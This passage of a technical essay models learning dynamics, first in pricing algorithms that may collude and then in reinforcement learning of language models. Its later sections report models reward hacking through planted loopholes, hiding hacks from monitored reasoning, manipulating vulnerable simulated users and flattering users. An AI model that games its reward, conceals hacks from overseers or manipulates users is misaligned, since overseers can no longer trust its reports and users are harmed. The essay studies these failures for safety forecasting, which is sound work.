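Leaving the competitive state is harder. There, charging 0.2 has a value of 1, and every higher price has a value of 0.9. If one seller tries a higher price, it sells nothing, and its target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the table doesn't change. Escaping therefore takes at least two exploratory moves. From any other resting state, a single exploratory move can lead to another resting state closer to competition, and a chain of such moves reaches the competitive state. If each seller explores with probability ε, single moves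 have a probability of order ε and pairs of moves have a probability of order ε². As ε goes to zero, the learners therefore spend almost all their time in the competitive state, which makes it the only stochastically stable one.

Prices rarely fall steadily as the sellers undercut each other. If a seller explores a price of 0.2 while its best entry is still 5, the target is 0.2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7, although a seller that charged 0.2 forever could earn a discounted total of at most 2. Once the seller starts choosing 0.2 regularly, its estimate for that price falls until it abandons the price, and both sellers may jump back to high prices.

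Each price cycle still removes some of the inflation because, apart from ties, a seller abandons its preferred price only after the entry for that price has fallen. But further exploration can restore the inflation, and Xu and Zhao compare the process to a random walk with the competitive state at one end. They fitted a random-walk model to simulated convergence times. When both sellers explore at random, the walk almost always drifts away from competition, and the expected convergence time grows exponentially with the length of the walk. If at least one seller never explores unprofitable prices, the drift reverses and the time grows only linearly.

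Xu and Zhao confirmed convergence in accelerated simulations, but convergence time grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises. At high discount factors, increasing the learning rate first shortens convergence time, then lengthens it, then shortens it again.

### When every stable outcome is collusive

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, reach the opposite conclusion for a different kind of learner. Each firm holds a belief about its rivals' policies and plays a smoothed best reply to it. The firms keep their policies fixed for a long epoch while collecting noisy observations. At the end, a firm may test its belief against the data. If the belief fails, the firm draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the firm still draws a new one with probability

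ξ^(f(V)),

where ξ is a small number, V is the discounted profit the firm expects, and f is a positive increasing function. A firm that expects higher profits therefore explores less.

Beliefs that pass the tests correspond to approximate equilibria. Wang and Wu prove that the stochastically stable beliefs maximize the lowest f(V) among the firms. The worst-off firm explores most often, and one firm's new belief can make every other firm's belief fail its next test. An equilibrium therefore lasts roughly until its worst-off firm explores.

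Firms remember the last L public signals, so they can make future output depend on past output. Raising L never lowers the lowest f(V) in the selected equilibria, because firms can ignore the extra signals and behave as before. In a repeated Cournot market where firms are patient enough, remember enough signals and monitoring is accurate enough, suitable learning parameters make every stochastically stable outcome collusive, meaning that the least profitable firm earns more than the lowest profit in the competitive equilibrium. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level.

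This selection can be very slow. In the linear Cournot market with δ = 0.98, V is 5.56 under competition and 6.25 at the monopoly output. With f(V) = V and ξ = 0.01, a firm is about 25 times as likely to abandon a competitive belief as a monopoly one. But its chance of abandoning the competitive belief is about 8 × 10⁻¹² per test, so competition would last for tens of billions of tests. Whatever the value of ξ, making the monopoly outcome R times as durable as competition means waiting about R⁸ tests for competition to break down. A steeper f would shorten the wait for a given R.

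### Why the verdicts differ

| | Possnig | Xu and Zhao | Wang and Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A shared state, such as A or B | None | The last L public signals |
| Updating | Small steps toward a best reply | One table entry per round, at a fixed learning rate | New beliefs, drawn at random |
| Exploration | Noise added to the policy | Similar rates for all prices | Rarer when expected profit is higher |
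| Limit | Steps shrink to zero | Exploration goes to zero | Exploration and test errors go to zero |
| Verdict | Depends on the memory rule | Competitive | Collusive, under the stated conditions |

Memory determines whether collusion can be an equilibrium. Xu and Zhao's sellers would each gain by undercutting a high common price, so their high prices are mistakes that persist because the sellers have explored too little. These sellers aren't colluding under the stricter definition of Pai and colleagues. Collusion can be an equilibrium for Wang and Wu's firms because they remember what happened earlier.

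The exploration rule can also reverse which outcome lasts, even without memory. Xu and Zhao cite a 2024 result by Dolgopolov that, with softmax exploration, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be stochastically stable. In the pricing example, suppose the entry for a price of 1 is 5 and all others are 3. At a temperature of 0.1, each other price is about two billionths as likely to be chosen as the price with the highest entry. In the competitive state, where the entries are 1 and 0.9, each higher price is 37% as likely to be chosen as the price with the highest entry. Learners therefore leave high prices less readily than low ones, the reverse of what happens with uniform exploration. Wang and Wu build a similar bias into their learners by making profitable firms explore less.

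The way sellers update their estimates also matters. Xu and Zhao's sellers learn only about the price they just charged, so outdated estimates for other prices can remain indefinitely. If the sellers updated their estimates for all prices every round, using what each price would have earned, only the competitive outcome could persist, even without exploration.

Possnig's result concerns learners with shrinking steps, which can settle permanently in any stable equilibrium. The theory does not establish which of these equilibria are more likely.

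None of the three analyses covers tabular Q-learners that remember past prices, the kind used in the best-known simulations. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) does cover Q-learning with finite memory, along with several gradient-based methods, and proves a folk theorem. Folk theorems establish that a wide range of payoffs is possible, but not which of them a given pair of learners will reach.

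### What a regulator would need to know

These theories came after the simulations of 2008 and 2020, so they explain those results only in retrospect. Xu and Zhao's model also explains convergence times in retrospect, since they estimated it from simulated data, although it predicted new runs well too. Possnig's eigenvalue condition is a forecast because it takes the market and the memory rule as inputs and excludes an outcome before anyone trains a learner. So far, tests of the condition have used markets whose demand and costs Possnig chose.

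To apply the calculation to a real market, a regulator would need to estimate demand and costs, which determine b, u₂ and u₁₁, and how heavily the firms discount the future. The regulator would also need to know what information the algorithms store, how often that stored state changes and how strongly output affects those changes. Possnig suggests that such data would support a test of whether firms could learn a given equilibrium. The calculation is easy for a state with two values. For a neural network with a large internal memory, someone would first have to find a short description of the information it stores.

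One of the two policies that Possnig (2026) evaluates would limit the data that algorithms may use. The Cournot example suggests that such a limit would have to cover memory as well. Direction-switching memory and last-price memory both use only the public price as market data. The risk of collusion comes from one stored bit and the rule for flipping it, which an inspector who checked only the program's data feeds would miss.

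The other policy is to impose competition among the companies that supply pricing software. Possnig's model gives a possible reason, because it assumes that all firms track the same state, which is more likely when they buy the same program than when their programs summarize the past differently.

High prices are consistent with both a stable collusive equilibrium and the slow decline that Xu and Zhao describe. A regulator with copies of the programs could freeze their learning, force one seller to cut its price for a single round, and watch how the other responds. A seller without memory would carry on as before. A seller that retaliates for a while and then returns to the high price has learned to punish, and waiting for its prices to fall may be futile. Even without punishment, waiting could be a poor policy if the product would go off sale before the programs reached competitive prices.

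## Reinforcement learning of language models

A language model has billions of parameters, too many to write out its mean field. But the chance that it answers a given prompt badly is a single number, and researchers have derived equations for how that number changes during training.

In reinforcement learning on graded answers, the language model is a policy whose state is the prompt and whose action is the whole answer. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and a policy gradient update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a set of tests for a program, a comparison with a known solution, a network trained on human ratings, or another language model.

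A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, weights that answer in the policy gradient. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If six of the eight pass, each pass gets 0.58 and each failure −1.73. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model.

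### An equation for a noisy grader

Graders make mistakes, such as when a test misses a bug or a model acting as judge rejects a correct proof. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked whether such mistakes only slow training or change where it ends.

Let p be the probability of a bad answer to one prompt. The grader passes good answers at rate a and bad answers at rate b, and J = a − b. The standard deviation of the scores is σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q = a − Jp is the share of all answers that pass. Good answers score higher than bad ones by J on average, so their average advantage is higher by J/σ. The logit of p therefore falls at the rate p(1 − p)J/σ, and p follows

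dp/dt = −(J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

Apart from the factor J/σ, this is the ODE of the two-action policy gradient learner from earlier sections.

If J is positive, p falls to 0 from any starting value below 1. If J is negative, p rises to 1. If J is zero, the ODE has no drift and only noise moves p.

A grader that passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones has J = 0.7, so the model learns. Starting from p = 0.5, the ODE takes about 8 units of time to reach p = 0.1 and about 52 to reach p = 0.01. With a perfect grader, it takes 5 and 20 units. A grader that passes 40% of good answers and 50% of bad ones has J = −0.1, so the model gets worse, and p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in about 66 units.

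### How well the equation fits

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 updates with groups of eight. They randomly flipped the real tests' verdicts to produce the chosen error rates, and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems.

The last two columns below show each change in accuracy divided by the change under a perfect grader. The ODE's figures are calculated here from its starting speed, with p set to 0.87 for every problem.

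| Passes good answers | Passes bad answers | J | Final accuracy | Relative change, measured | Relative change, ODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | 0.08 | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −1.6 | −0.07 |

Rad and colleagues set out to test whether the sign of J predicts if accuracy will rise or fall, and it did. The ODE also roughly matched the speed of learning when J was positive, but at J = −0.1 accuracy collapsed much faster than the ODE predicted. Under the ODE, this decline should start at no more than about a tenth of the speed of learning with a perfect grader, whatever the mix of easy and hard problems. Rad and colleagues suggest that a worsening model may write longer answers, which score zero if they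 exceed the length limit. Good answers would then fail more often, making the true J lower than the intended −0.1.

Of the two graders with J = 0.3, one passes every good answer and the other never passes a bad one. The ODE predicts that the first works better late in training, because p then shrinks like 1/t² instead of 1/t. In the experiment, the second did better. Rad and colleagues take this as support for their late-time rates, but it is the opposite of what those rates predict. It does agree with the ODE's starting speeds, since a model that is usually wrong learns more from a grader that never passes bad answers.

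Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the speed of learning but not its final result, as long as J is positive. The runs ended at clearly different accuracies, so they were too short to confirm this. On hard problems, even a perfect grader may provide little signal for learning. If each answer has a 99% chance of being bad (p = 0.99), about 92% of groups of eight contain no good answer.

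### Staying close to the starting model

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the new and old models give to the new model's answers. In Rad and colleagues' version, a penalty of weight β adds this term to dp/dt:

−β p(1 − p)(logit p − logit p₀),

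where p₀ is the starting model's value of p. Training then stops short of 0 or 1. With p₀ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the rest point is at p = 0.07 for a perfect grader, 0.12 for the grader with J = 0.7, and 0.62 for the one that passes 40% of good answers and 50% of bad ones. So with a penalty, noise in the grader does change the end state, even when J is positive.

Rad and colleagues state that this rest point is always unique, but their equation can have more than one. With the J = 0.7 grader, p₀ = 0.99 and β = 0.05, it has attractors at about p = 0.98 and p = 0.24. A model that starts at 0.99 moves to 0.98 and stays there, because good answers are too rare for the reward to overcome the penalty.

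Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies a version of GRPO that takes the largest possible steps. Each round finds the best policy for the current advantages and the KL penalty, and then recomputes the advantages. The grader is perfect. If s is the probability of success and s₀ its starting value, then

logit sₙ₊₁ = logit s₀ + 1/(β√(sₙ(1 − sₙ))).

A small constant inside the square root keeps the last term finite. Since that term is positive, every fixed point is above s₀. With s₀ = 0.2 and β = 1, the success rate rises from 20% to 75%, then falls to 72% and 70%, and settles at 68%.

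The sequence converges locally to a fixed point s if β is greater than about |2s − 1|/(2√(s(1 − s))). Otherwise it can keep overshooting forever. With s₀ = 0.001 and β = 5, the success rate jumps from 0.1% to 35%, falls back to 0.15% and then rises to 14%. The developer who fully retrained a policy after each response in Death in Damascus had the same problem, because each round of retraining overcorrected for the previous one.

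Mroueh trained a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school math problems with β = 0.1. Average success on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. At this β, the formula predicts almost 100% success on any question the model sometimes solves. Success rose quickly to 100% on some questions but oscillated on others. It hardly changed on questions the model had never solved, as the formula predicts. The average gap between measured success and the predicted fixed points shrank during training but leveled off above zero, which Mroueh attributes to sampling and optimization errors.

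### Settling on a few solutions

A prompt can have many correct answers that all earn the same reward, but training favors the more common ones. In Rad and colleagues' extended equation, if two correct methods make up 60% and 40% of the correct answers, the first method's share grows and the second's shrinks, because the more common method appears in more samples and so gets more updates. When J is positive, the method that is most common at the start eventually replaces the others.

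*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) describes a similar effect in diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill it in over several steps. Many sequences of steps can lead to the same text, and the reward depends only on the text. Moving probability from one of these paths to another leaves the expected reward unchanged, so the objective is flat in that direction, like the line of solutions in average-reward Q-learning. But the learner updates only the paths it samples, so a path that happens to be sampled slightly more often early on becomes more likely and is then sampled even more often. Ahmadi and colleagues call this trajectory locking.

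The paper proposes an alternative, TraFL, that trains towards a fixed target. The target multiplies each path's probability under the starting model by a factor that grows with the reward. In the paper's tests, a language model judged which of two sets of 16 answers used more varied methods. Among correct solutions to math problems, it judged TraFL's set more varied than the starting model's in 12.4% of cases and less varied in 5.1%, with ties in the rest. For an ordinary reward-maximizing method, the figures were 7.5% and 10.0%, which is not a significant difference. On coding problems, that method's samples were clearly less varied than the starting model's, but the difference disappeared when the judge saw only correct solutions. The evidence that locking reduces the range of correct solutions is therefore weaker than the argument for the mechanism.

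*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) varied the balance between rewarding successes and punishing failures in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Giving successes more weight made the models' outputs less varied, because correct answers resemble one another. Giving failures more weight kept outputs varied at first, but the changes to the models' parameters became concentrated in a single direction, and both reward and the variety of solutions eventually fell.

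### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task. For example, a programming model might detect the tests and print the expected outputs. Such tricks make J depend on the policy, because the more often a model uses them, the larger the share of its bad answers that the grader accepts.

The following illustration is not from Rad and colleagues. Suppose the grader passes 90% of good answers, 20% of ordinary mistakes and all tricks, and a share p of the bad answers are tricks. The pass rate for bad answers is then 0.2 + 0.8p, so

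J = 0.9 − (0.2 + 0.8p) = 0.7 − 0.8p.

J changes sign at p = 0.875. Below this value the drift leads to p = 0, and above it to p = 1, so the system has two attractors with an unstable rest point between them. If the model initially answers a prompt correctly 15% of the time, training leads it to good answers, but if it starts at 10%, training leads it to tricks. One training run could produce honest work on easier prompts and cheating on harder ones, and a developer who measured J only on the easier prompts would miss the problem.

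This example ties the number of tricks to the number of bad answers. If training can make tricks more common independently, the good attractor disappears. Once ordinary mistakes are gone, good answers that pass 90% of the time compete with tricks that always pass, so J = −0.1. The takeover can still be slow. A trick with a starting probability of 1% takes about 300 units of time to reach one half, and one with a starting probability of 0.01% takes about 30,000. The grader's flaw determines the end state, but training may stop before the takeover is visible if the model rarely produces the trick at the start.

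With a fixed J, p can only move in one direction, but real performance often improves before it collapses. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on math problems with a loophole planted in the prompts. The measured reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 updates. The true reward, evaluated without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. A KL penalty of weight 0.001 did not prevent this. That is unsurprising given Rad and colleagues' equation, where the rest point for negative J moves towards p = 1 as the penalty gets weaker.

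Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that KL penalties also slow learning, and that some developers have dropped them for tasks with rule-based rewards. Ackermann and colleagues instead penalize large gradients, because they expect the reward to be less accurate at sharp peaks. In one experiment, the judge was a language model with access to the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model being trained learned to fool the judge, and the gradient grew as the true reward collapsed. The gradient penalty prevented the collapse.

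In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of penalty only delayed hacking. The true reward with the penalty was 0.39 after one pass through the data and zero after two. One reason may be that the penalty preserves the rest points of the original mean field. Wherever the gradient of the reward is zero, the gradient of its squared length is also zero, so a maximum where the policy hacks the reward is still an attractor. The penalty changes only which paths lead there and how long they take.

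Deng and colleagues' method changes the mean field more drastically. They train briefly on clean data, record the main directions in which the weights move, and then keep only the parts of later updates that lie in those directions. The true reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. This is a preliminary study of one small model, and the method requires clean data for the task.

### Rewards that developers did not intend

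An ODE can forecast training only if it contains every term that drives the updates, and developers may not know all of them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Figures for the run come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

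Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled and mentioned ones fell by about a tenth. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant.

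The accident added a term to the mean field. A hack reduced the reward only when the model described it. Policy gradient therefore shifted probability from open hacks to silent ones, regardless of its effect on the total probability of hacking. A forecast based on the developers' intended reward would have left out this term. The run doesn't show where the drift would have ended, because the silent share could have kept rising after 36.4%.

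*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a KL penalty learned to hack while writing in their reasoning that they were solving the problem. This may be because the starting model rarely writes about cheating, so the penalty discourages describing a hack openly.

User feedback is another reward that a model can exploit. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave high ratings to manipulative or deceptive answers. The models learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognize them and behaved well with everyone else. Further safety training and filtering by other language models helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

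The noisy-grader ODE suggests why a small minority of vulnerable users is enough. If a model can tell two groups of users apart, each group has its own p and J. With J = 0.7 for 98% of users and J = −0.1 for the vulnerable 2%, the average J is 0.68, which looks safe, but the model still gets worse for the 2%.

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

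Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for calculating how much each training pressure makes a given trait more or less common. The method could reveal an unintended term in the mean field that someone reading the reward function would miss.

### Shared parameters, optimizers and short runs

Rad and colleagues' equation gives each prompt its own p, as if the model learned every prompt separately. But all prompts share the same parameters, so an update on one changes the answers to others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all prompts share a single p, which starts at 0.5. The grader has J = 0.7 on a tenth of the prompts, where it passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and J = −0.1 on the rest, where it passes 40% of good answers and 50% of bad ones. The average J is −0.02, so p rises even on the prompts where J is positive. Shared parameters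 can also spread a trick. A model that learns to detect tests on one problem may become more likely to use the trick on thousands of others, so it no longer has to start from a tiny probability on each.

Developers usually train with optimizers such as Adam, which can enlarge the step where recent gradients were small. This can speed up learning near p = 0 and p = 1, where the factor p²(1 − p)² makes it very slow. The rescaling would normally leave the direction of the drift unchanged with a single logit, but with many shared parameters it can also change the direction, and therefore which behavior comes to dominate. J may also change during training for reasons unrelated to the policy's behavior, for example if developers retrain the reward model.

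Finally, a run can be too short to reveal the end state. In the example where the trick starts at 0.01%, it would still be below 0.02% after a run of 10,000 units of time, so tests of the finished model would find almost no cheating.

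## The argument from limit sets to safety, premise by premise

A developer who knew the ODE of a training run could list the behaviors in which training can end, and look for dangerous ones before starting the run. The argument for forecasting safety this way has six premises:

1. The developer knows the mean field or can estimate it.
2. The learner's experience has long-run averages, and no single event matters more than they do.
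3. The developer can list the candidate limit sets.
4. The developer can tell in advance which candidate the run will reach.
5. The run is long enough for its limit to describe the trained system.
6. The limiting parameters reveal how the system will act on new inputs.

If all six premises hold, the developer can forecast the system's stable behavior. Less ambitious forecasts need fewer premises, and ruling a behavior out as an end state does not require premise 4. In the noisy-grader ODE, for example, bad answers cannot be the end state if the grader passes good answers more often than bad ones. To claim that one end state is likelier than another, such as honest work over cheating, the developer needs at least the probabilities of the candidates. To predict when a behavior will change, for instance that cheating will fall below 1% within 10,000 updates, the developer also needs speeds,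 which the limit-set theorem does not supply. Since all real training stops, the developer needs at least a rough estimate of the timing even to rely on a claim that training rules a behavior out.

### Premise 1: the mean field is known

The obvious objection is the size of language models. A developer can estimate a model's mean field at its current parameters by averaging the updates from many batches. But a forecast also needs the mean field at parameter values the run has not yet reached, and with billions of parameters, nobody can estimate it at all of them.

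A few summary numbers may be enough, though. *The RL Perceptron* (2023) reduces a simple policy learner with D parameters to ODEs in two quantities, which describe the size of its weights and their overlap with those of an ideal policy. The reduction is exact as D goes to infinity, and the equations were accurate at D = 900. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that a general theory is emerging from work of this kind. They see complexity as the main obstacle, since developers can record every weight and gradient. But they expect the theory to mainly predict averages, with less emphasis on worst-case bounds, and safety often depends on rare cases.

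Language models provide some direct evidence. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a rank-1 part of the change in a model's weights recovers over 99% of the gains in reasoning, and that this part evolves linearly during training. A rank-1 matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so a 4,000-by-4,000 one can be described with 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) used this linearity to extrapolate later checkpoints from early training. In three models, the extrapolated checkpoints did at least as well on a math test as the fully trained ones.

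Both methods need the early part of the run, so they forecast how that run will continue, not how training would go under a different reward. They also measure success by average scores. If a model misbehaved on one prompt in 10,000, the rank-1 summary could omit the part of the update that caused this without visibly changing the score.

*Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for a summary to be sufficient: its current value must determine its own rate of change. For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and w, an output u = aw, and a target of 2. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 1/2) both give an output of 1. Under gradient flow on half the squared error, the output rises at a rate of 2 from the first pair and 4.25 from the second, because the rate also depends on K = a² + w². So u alone is not a sufficient summary.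 Adding K makes it sufficient, but the pair (u, K) contains as many numbers as the network has weights.

In a larger example, a network with 240 hidden neurons and 720 parameters, 15 averages reproduced the outputs on three training inputs with an error of about 10⁻¹³. This works only while no neuron switches on or off at any of those inputs. The training was also noiseless and supervised, and no comparable summary exists for a language model.

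The mean field can also depend on engineering details. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, increased the numerical precision of a model's final layer, and the pass rate at which they expected training to level off rose from 52% to 61%. The change reduced a mismatch between the software that generated answers and the software that computed updates. A developer who worked only from the reward function would have had no reason to expect this increase.

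### Premise 2: averages matter more than single events

Suppose a learner must choose between two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to no reward, and the learner doesn't know which is which. No learning rule can guarantee the better outcome, because the learner can't undo its first choice. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, call such situations traps and ask what conditions an environment must meet for a learner to succeed without knowing the environment exactly.

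An environment is called recoverable if, after any finite history, some policy can still reach the best long-run average. There is a proof that, for any countable list of recoverable environments, a single policy comes arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often, whichever environment is the true one. Its average may still repeatedly fall away from the best in between.

For the average to converge to the best value, recovery must also be fast. Ryabko and Hutter call an environment value-stable if, after any k actions, a policy that knows the environment can catch up with one that acted optimally from the start, except for a loss that becomes negligible relative to k. The law of large numbers must also hold equally well after every history. For any countable list of value-stable environments, some policy attains the best average in each of them. A finite Markov decision process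 is value-stable if some policy keeps revisiting all its states.

One example shows why speed matters. Action *a* always gives a reward of 1. Action *b* either never gives a reward, or gives 2 once the learner has chosen it more times in a row than it has ever chosen *a*. In some versions, *b* also gives nothing until the number of times the learner has chosen *a* reaches an unknown threshold, so one failed test doesn't show that *b* is worthless. After a million choices of *a*, another test takes about a million unrewarded rounds and cuts the average reward to about one half. A learner that keeps testing *b* will suffer this drop repeatedly if *b* is worthless, but one that stops testing could miss a reward of 2 forever.

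Ryabko and Hutter also prove a result for environments with traps, but it guarantees only the average reward that remains attainable after the worst possible history. If some mistake leads to zero reward forever, the guaranteed average is zero.

Traps are a problem for any theorem that assumes endless exploration, because a learner that falls into one can't keep exploring. If each step carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal exploratory action, a learner has about a 63% chance of taking one within 10,000 steps, and only a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 100,000. Even in a recoverable environment, the long-run average can leave out a disaster, since a single loss of a million units of reward has no effect on an average over infinitely many steps.

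Developers can avoid much of this during training by resetting the environment. In a simulator, a crash is an episode with a low reward, and a language model that deletes every file in a test environment gets a fresh copy for the next attempt. Premise 2 is therefore reasonable for many training runs, but much less so for deployment, where nobody can reset the world. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists a trap-aware guarantee as an open problem. Such a guarantee would show that a learner's regret per step still goes to zero when the environment contains traps and may not be among those the learner considers possible.

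### Premise 3: the developer can list the candidates

Even when the ODE is known, the list of candidate limit sets may be useless. In matching pennies, every pair of policies is chain recurrent, so this test rules none out. In larger games, the relevant sets can be intractable to compute.

However, ruling out a behavior doesn't require a complete list. Let p be the probability of a harmful behavior as a function of the parameters, and suppose p falls along the mean field wherever it is between 1% and 99%. If the parameters stay bounded, every limit set must then lie entirely below 1% or entirely above 99%, because a chain with small enough jumps cannot climb back through the band. A run in which p keeps returning to values below 99% must therefore end with p below 1%. The eigenvalue condition for pricing algorithms likewise excluded the competitive outcome without listing all the alternatives.

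The word "wherever" makes this condition hard to verify, because the developer of a large network can check the sign of the drift only at sampled parameter values, and an exception could lie between them. UK AISI asks which attractors exist in neural network training, which summary variables tell them apart, and how the answers change in reinforcement learning, where the data shift with the policy. It suggests tracking variables such as the local learning coefficient, which measures a model's effective complexity near its current parameters. These are still research questions, and a developer could not yet use the answers to certify a model.

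### Premise 4: the developer can tell which candidate the run will reach

Runs with identical architectures can end in qualitatively different solutions. In UK AISI's example, some models memorize their data while others generalize. A learner that starts near a basin boundary can end up in either basin depending on its random seed, so in some cases a developer can give only the probability of each outcome.

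In many cases the starting policy narrows down the possible outcomes. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models a language model as choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the valid strategies that were most common at the start replace the others, as in Rad and colleagues' equation. With a vanishingly small penalty, training removes the strategies that fail on the training problems and keeps the starting proportions among those that work. A developer who knew the starting probabilities could then predict the result.

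Cheng and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training on math problems. They sampled 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions and used a language model to group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, which fits the theory. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the original model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search.

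This doesn't prove that training created new strategies, because a strategy with a starting probability of 5% would be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time. Starting probabilities are hard to estimate from samples, and the behaviors that matter for safety may be much rarer. A developer would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a trick that the model uses once in 10,000 answers. If training then favors the trick, the forecast depends on a probability that ordinary testing would have estimated as zero.

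### Premise 5: the run is long enough

A learner may take so long to reach its limiting behavior that the limit doesn't matter in practice. Escape from an attractor can take exponentially long, and some drifts slow down so much that no computer could finish the run. Many developers therefore fit a curve to early training instead of analyzing the limit.

Khatri and colleagues use an S-shaped curve for the pass rate R after an amount of computing C:

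R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B is the steepness. With B = 2, a run achieves 90% of the gain when its compute C reaches 3M. The curve was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, leaving out the earliest part, and extrapolated to 100,000. The measured pass rates stayed close to the prediction through all 7,400 steps. Across three repeated runs of the same method, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02.

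This is a successful dated forecast, which the limit-set theorem cannot provide. Such forecasts require a stable training method, which Khatri and colleagues first had to find, in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Early results can also mislead without a fitted curve. For example, larger batches were slower at first but reached a higher ceiling.

Cheng and colleagues tested how well such curves extrapolate. They fitted the S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued training to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the run on math problems stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling, while a run that also included coding problems flattened out on several tests. Predictions held up well on math but were less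 reliable on coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified version of their model, both formulas approximate the same dynamics over a limited range. A good early fit is therefore weak evidence for or against a ceiling.

A bigger problem for safety is that these curves extrapolate reward, not conduct. Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. An honest model and a model that fools the grader could produce the same curve. The planted-loophole experiment showed how far measured and true reward can diverge. Even two measures of honest ability can diverge. With smaller batches, Khatri and colleagues saw scores on other math tests stagnate while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept improving.

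A developer could instead fit a curve to the frequency of a bad behavior, but a rare behavior provides no data until late in training. Suppose the odds of cheating start at one in a million and double every 500 updates. They reach about one in 1,000 after 5,000 updates and are about even after 10,000. A developer who checks 1,000 answers at each checkpoint would probably see no cheating for most of the first 5,000 updates, and a curve fitted to those zeros would predict more zeros.

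### Premise 6: the limit reveals behavior on new inputs

A network with frozen parameters has a definite response to every input, so the limit fixes its behavior in a mathematical sense. But very different policies can earn the same training reward, and training may settle on any of them.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) makes this precise with the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the trained agent's actions in training were optimal. The paper's example is the video game CoinRun, where the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible goals. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

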